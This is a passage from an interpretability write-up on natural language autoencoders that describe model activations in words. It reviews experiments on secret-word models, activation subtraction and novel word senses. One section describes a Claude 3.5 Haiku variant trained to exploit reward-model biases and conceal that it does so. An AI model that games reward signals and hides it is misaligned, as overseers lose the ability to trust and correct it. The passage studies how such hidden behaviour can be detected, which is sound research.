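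The best evidence that NLAs do more than this comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models, each with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. The study used NLAs made for the original models, without retraining them. The NLAs' descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

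A control makes text inversion an unlikely explanation. Torrielli and colleagues gave the models identical prompts that contained none of the three secret words. The descriptions of activations from these prompts named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing found further evidence in Qwen3-8B. They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essayist's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Descriptions that only repeated parts of the text should not have had this advantage.

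Both results concern familiar categories. The secret-word test also reverses the problem with unfamiliar words. In that test, the concept is present and the verbalizer has to supply the missing word, an ordinary English noun. With "vantage", the verbalizer would have to supply the concept for a word already on the page. An NLA that can recover "moon" from hints about the moon may not be able to describe the concept behind a model's use of "vantage".

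The test does suggest a way to limit repetition. An NLA for the original model still worked on the fine-tuned model, so someone studying a word that a model acquired during reinforcement learning could try an NLA from before that training. Its reconstructor would not have learned the new sense, so the word alone would no longer be enough to rebuild the activation.

### Closer to a novel term

One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to the problem. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught Haiku to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The text used to train the NLA never mentioned the study, yet some of the NLA's descriptions named it. An SAE trained on the same kind of general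 text had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the wider idea.

The verbalizer started as a copy of this version of Haiku, so it already had information about the study. This gives it an advantage over an outside explainer, which has only the ordinary meanings of words to work with. But the invented documents had described the study in plain English, and no such documents exist for "vantage". A verbalizer copied from o3 might even explain "vantage" with "overshadow". The result also depended on the layer, since the explanations from an NLA at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models.

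Old associations may be a bigger obstacle when a familiar word has a new sense. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites a finding that such associations can override the activation when a model describes it without special training. The paper's own method, Concept Lens, proposes several phrases and ranks them by how well they match the activation, regardless of how likely the model is to write them. The right phrase reached the top ten in 23% to 62% of cases when the method had to propose it, and in 80% to 99% when the researchers supplied it. A researcher could supply "account book" and "limits set by the user" as candidate meanings for "ledger" and compare their ranks. The tests used established concepts such as "black hole", so they don't show that this would work for a sense the model has made up.

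Subtracting activations could also help. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs combinations of activations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. They also subtracted an original model's activations from a secret-keeping model's on the same text, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

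The same could be done with "ledger" before and after the training that changed its meaning. If w is the part of the activation that identifies the word, o its ordinary meaning and m its new one, then:

(w + m) − (w + o) = m − o

The word cancels out, so the verbalizer is less likely to repeat it. Real activations won't separate as cleanly, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested only ordinary words.

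Trained tokens like those of Hewitt and colleagues would be a fairer test. Anthropic has released NLAs for two larger versions of Gemma 3, and researchers could add a token to one of those models. The NLA's vocabulary would not contain the new token, so the verbalizer could not repeat it and would have to describe it in other words.
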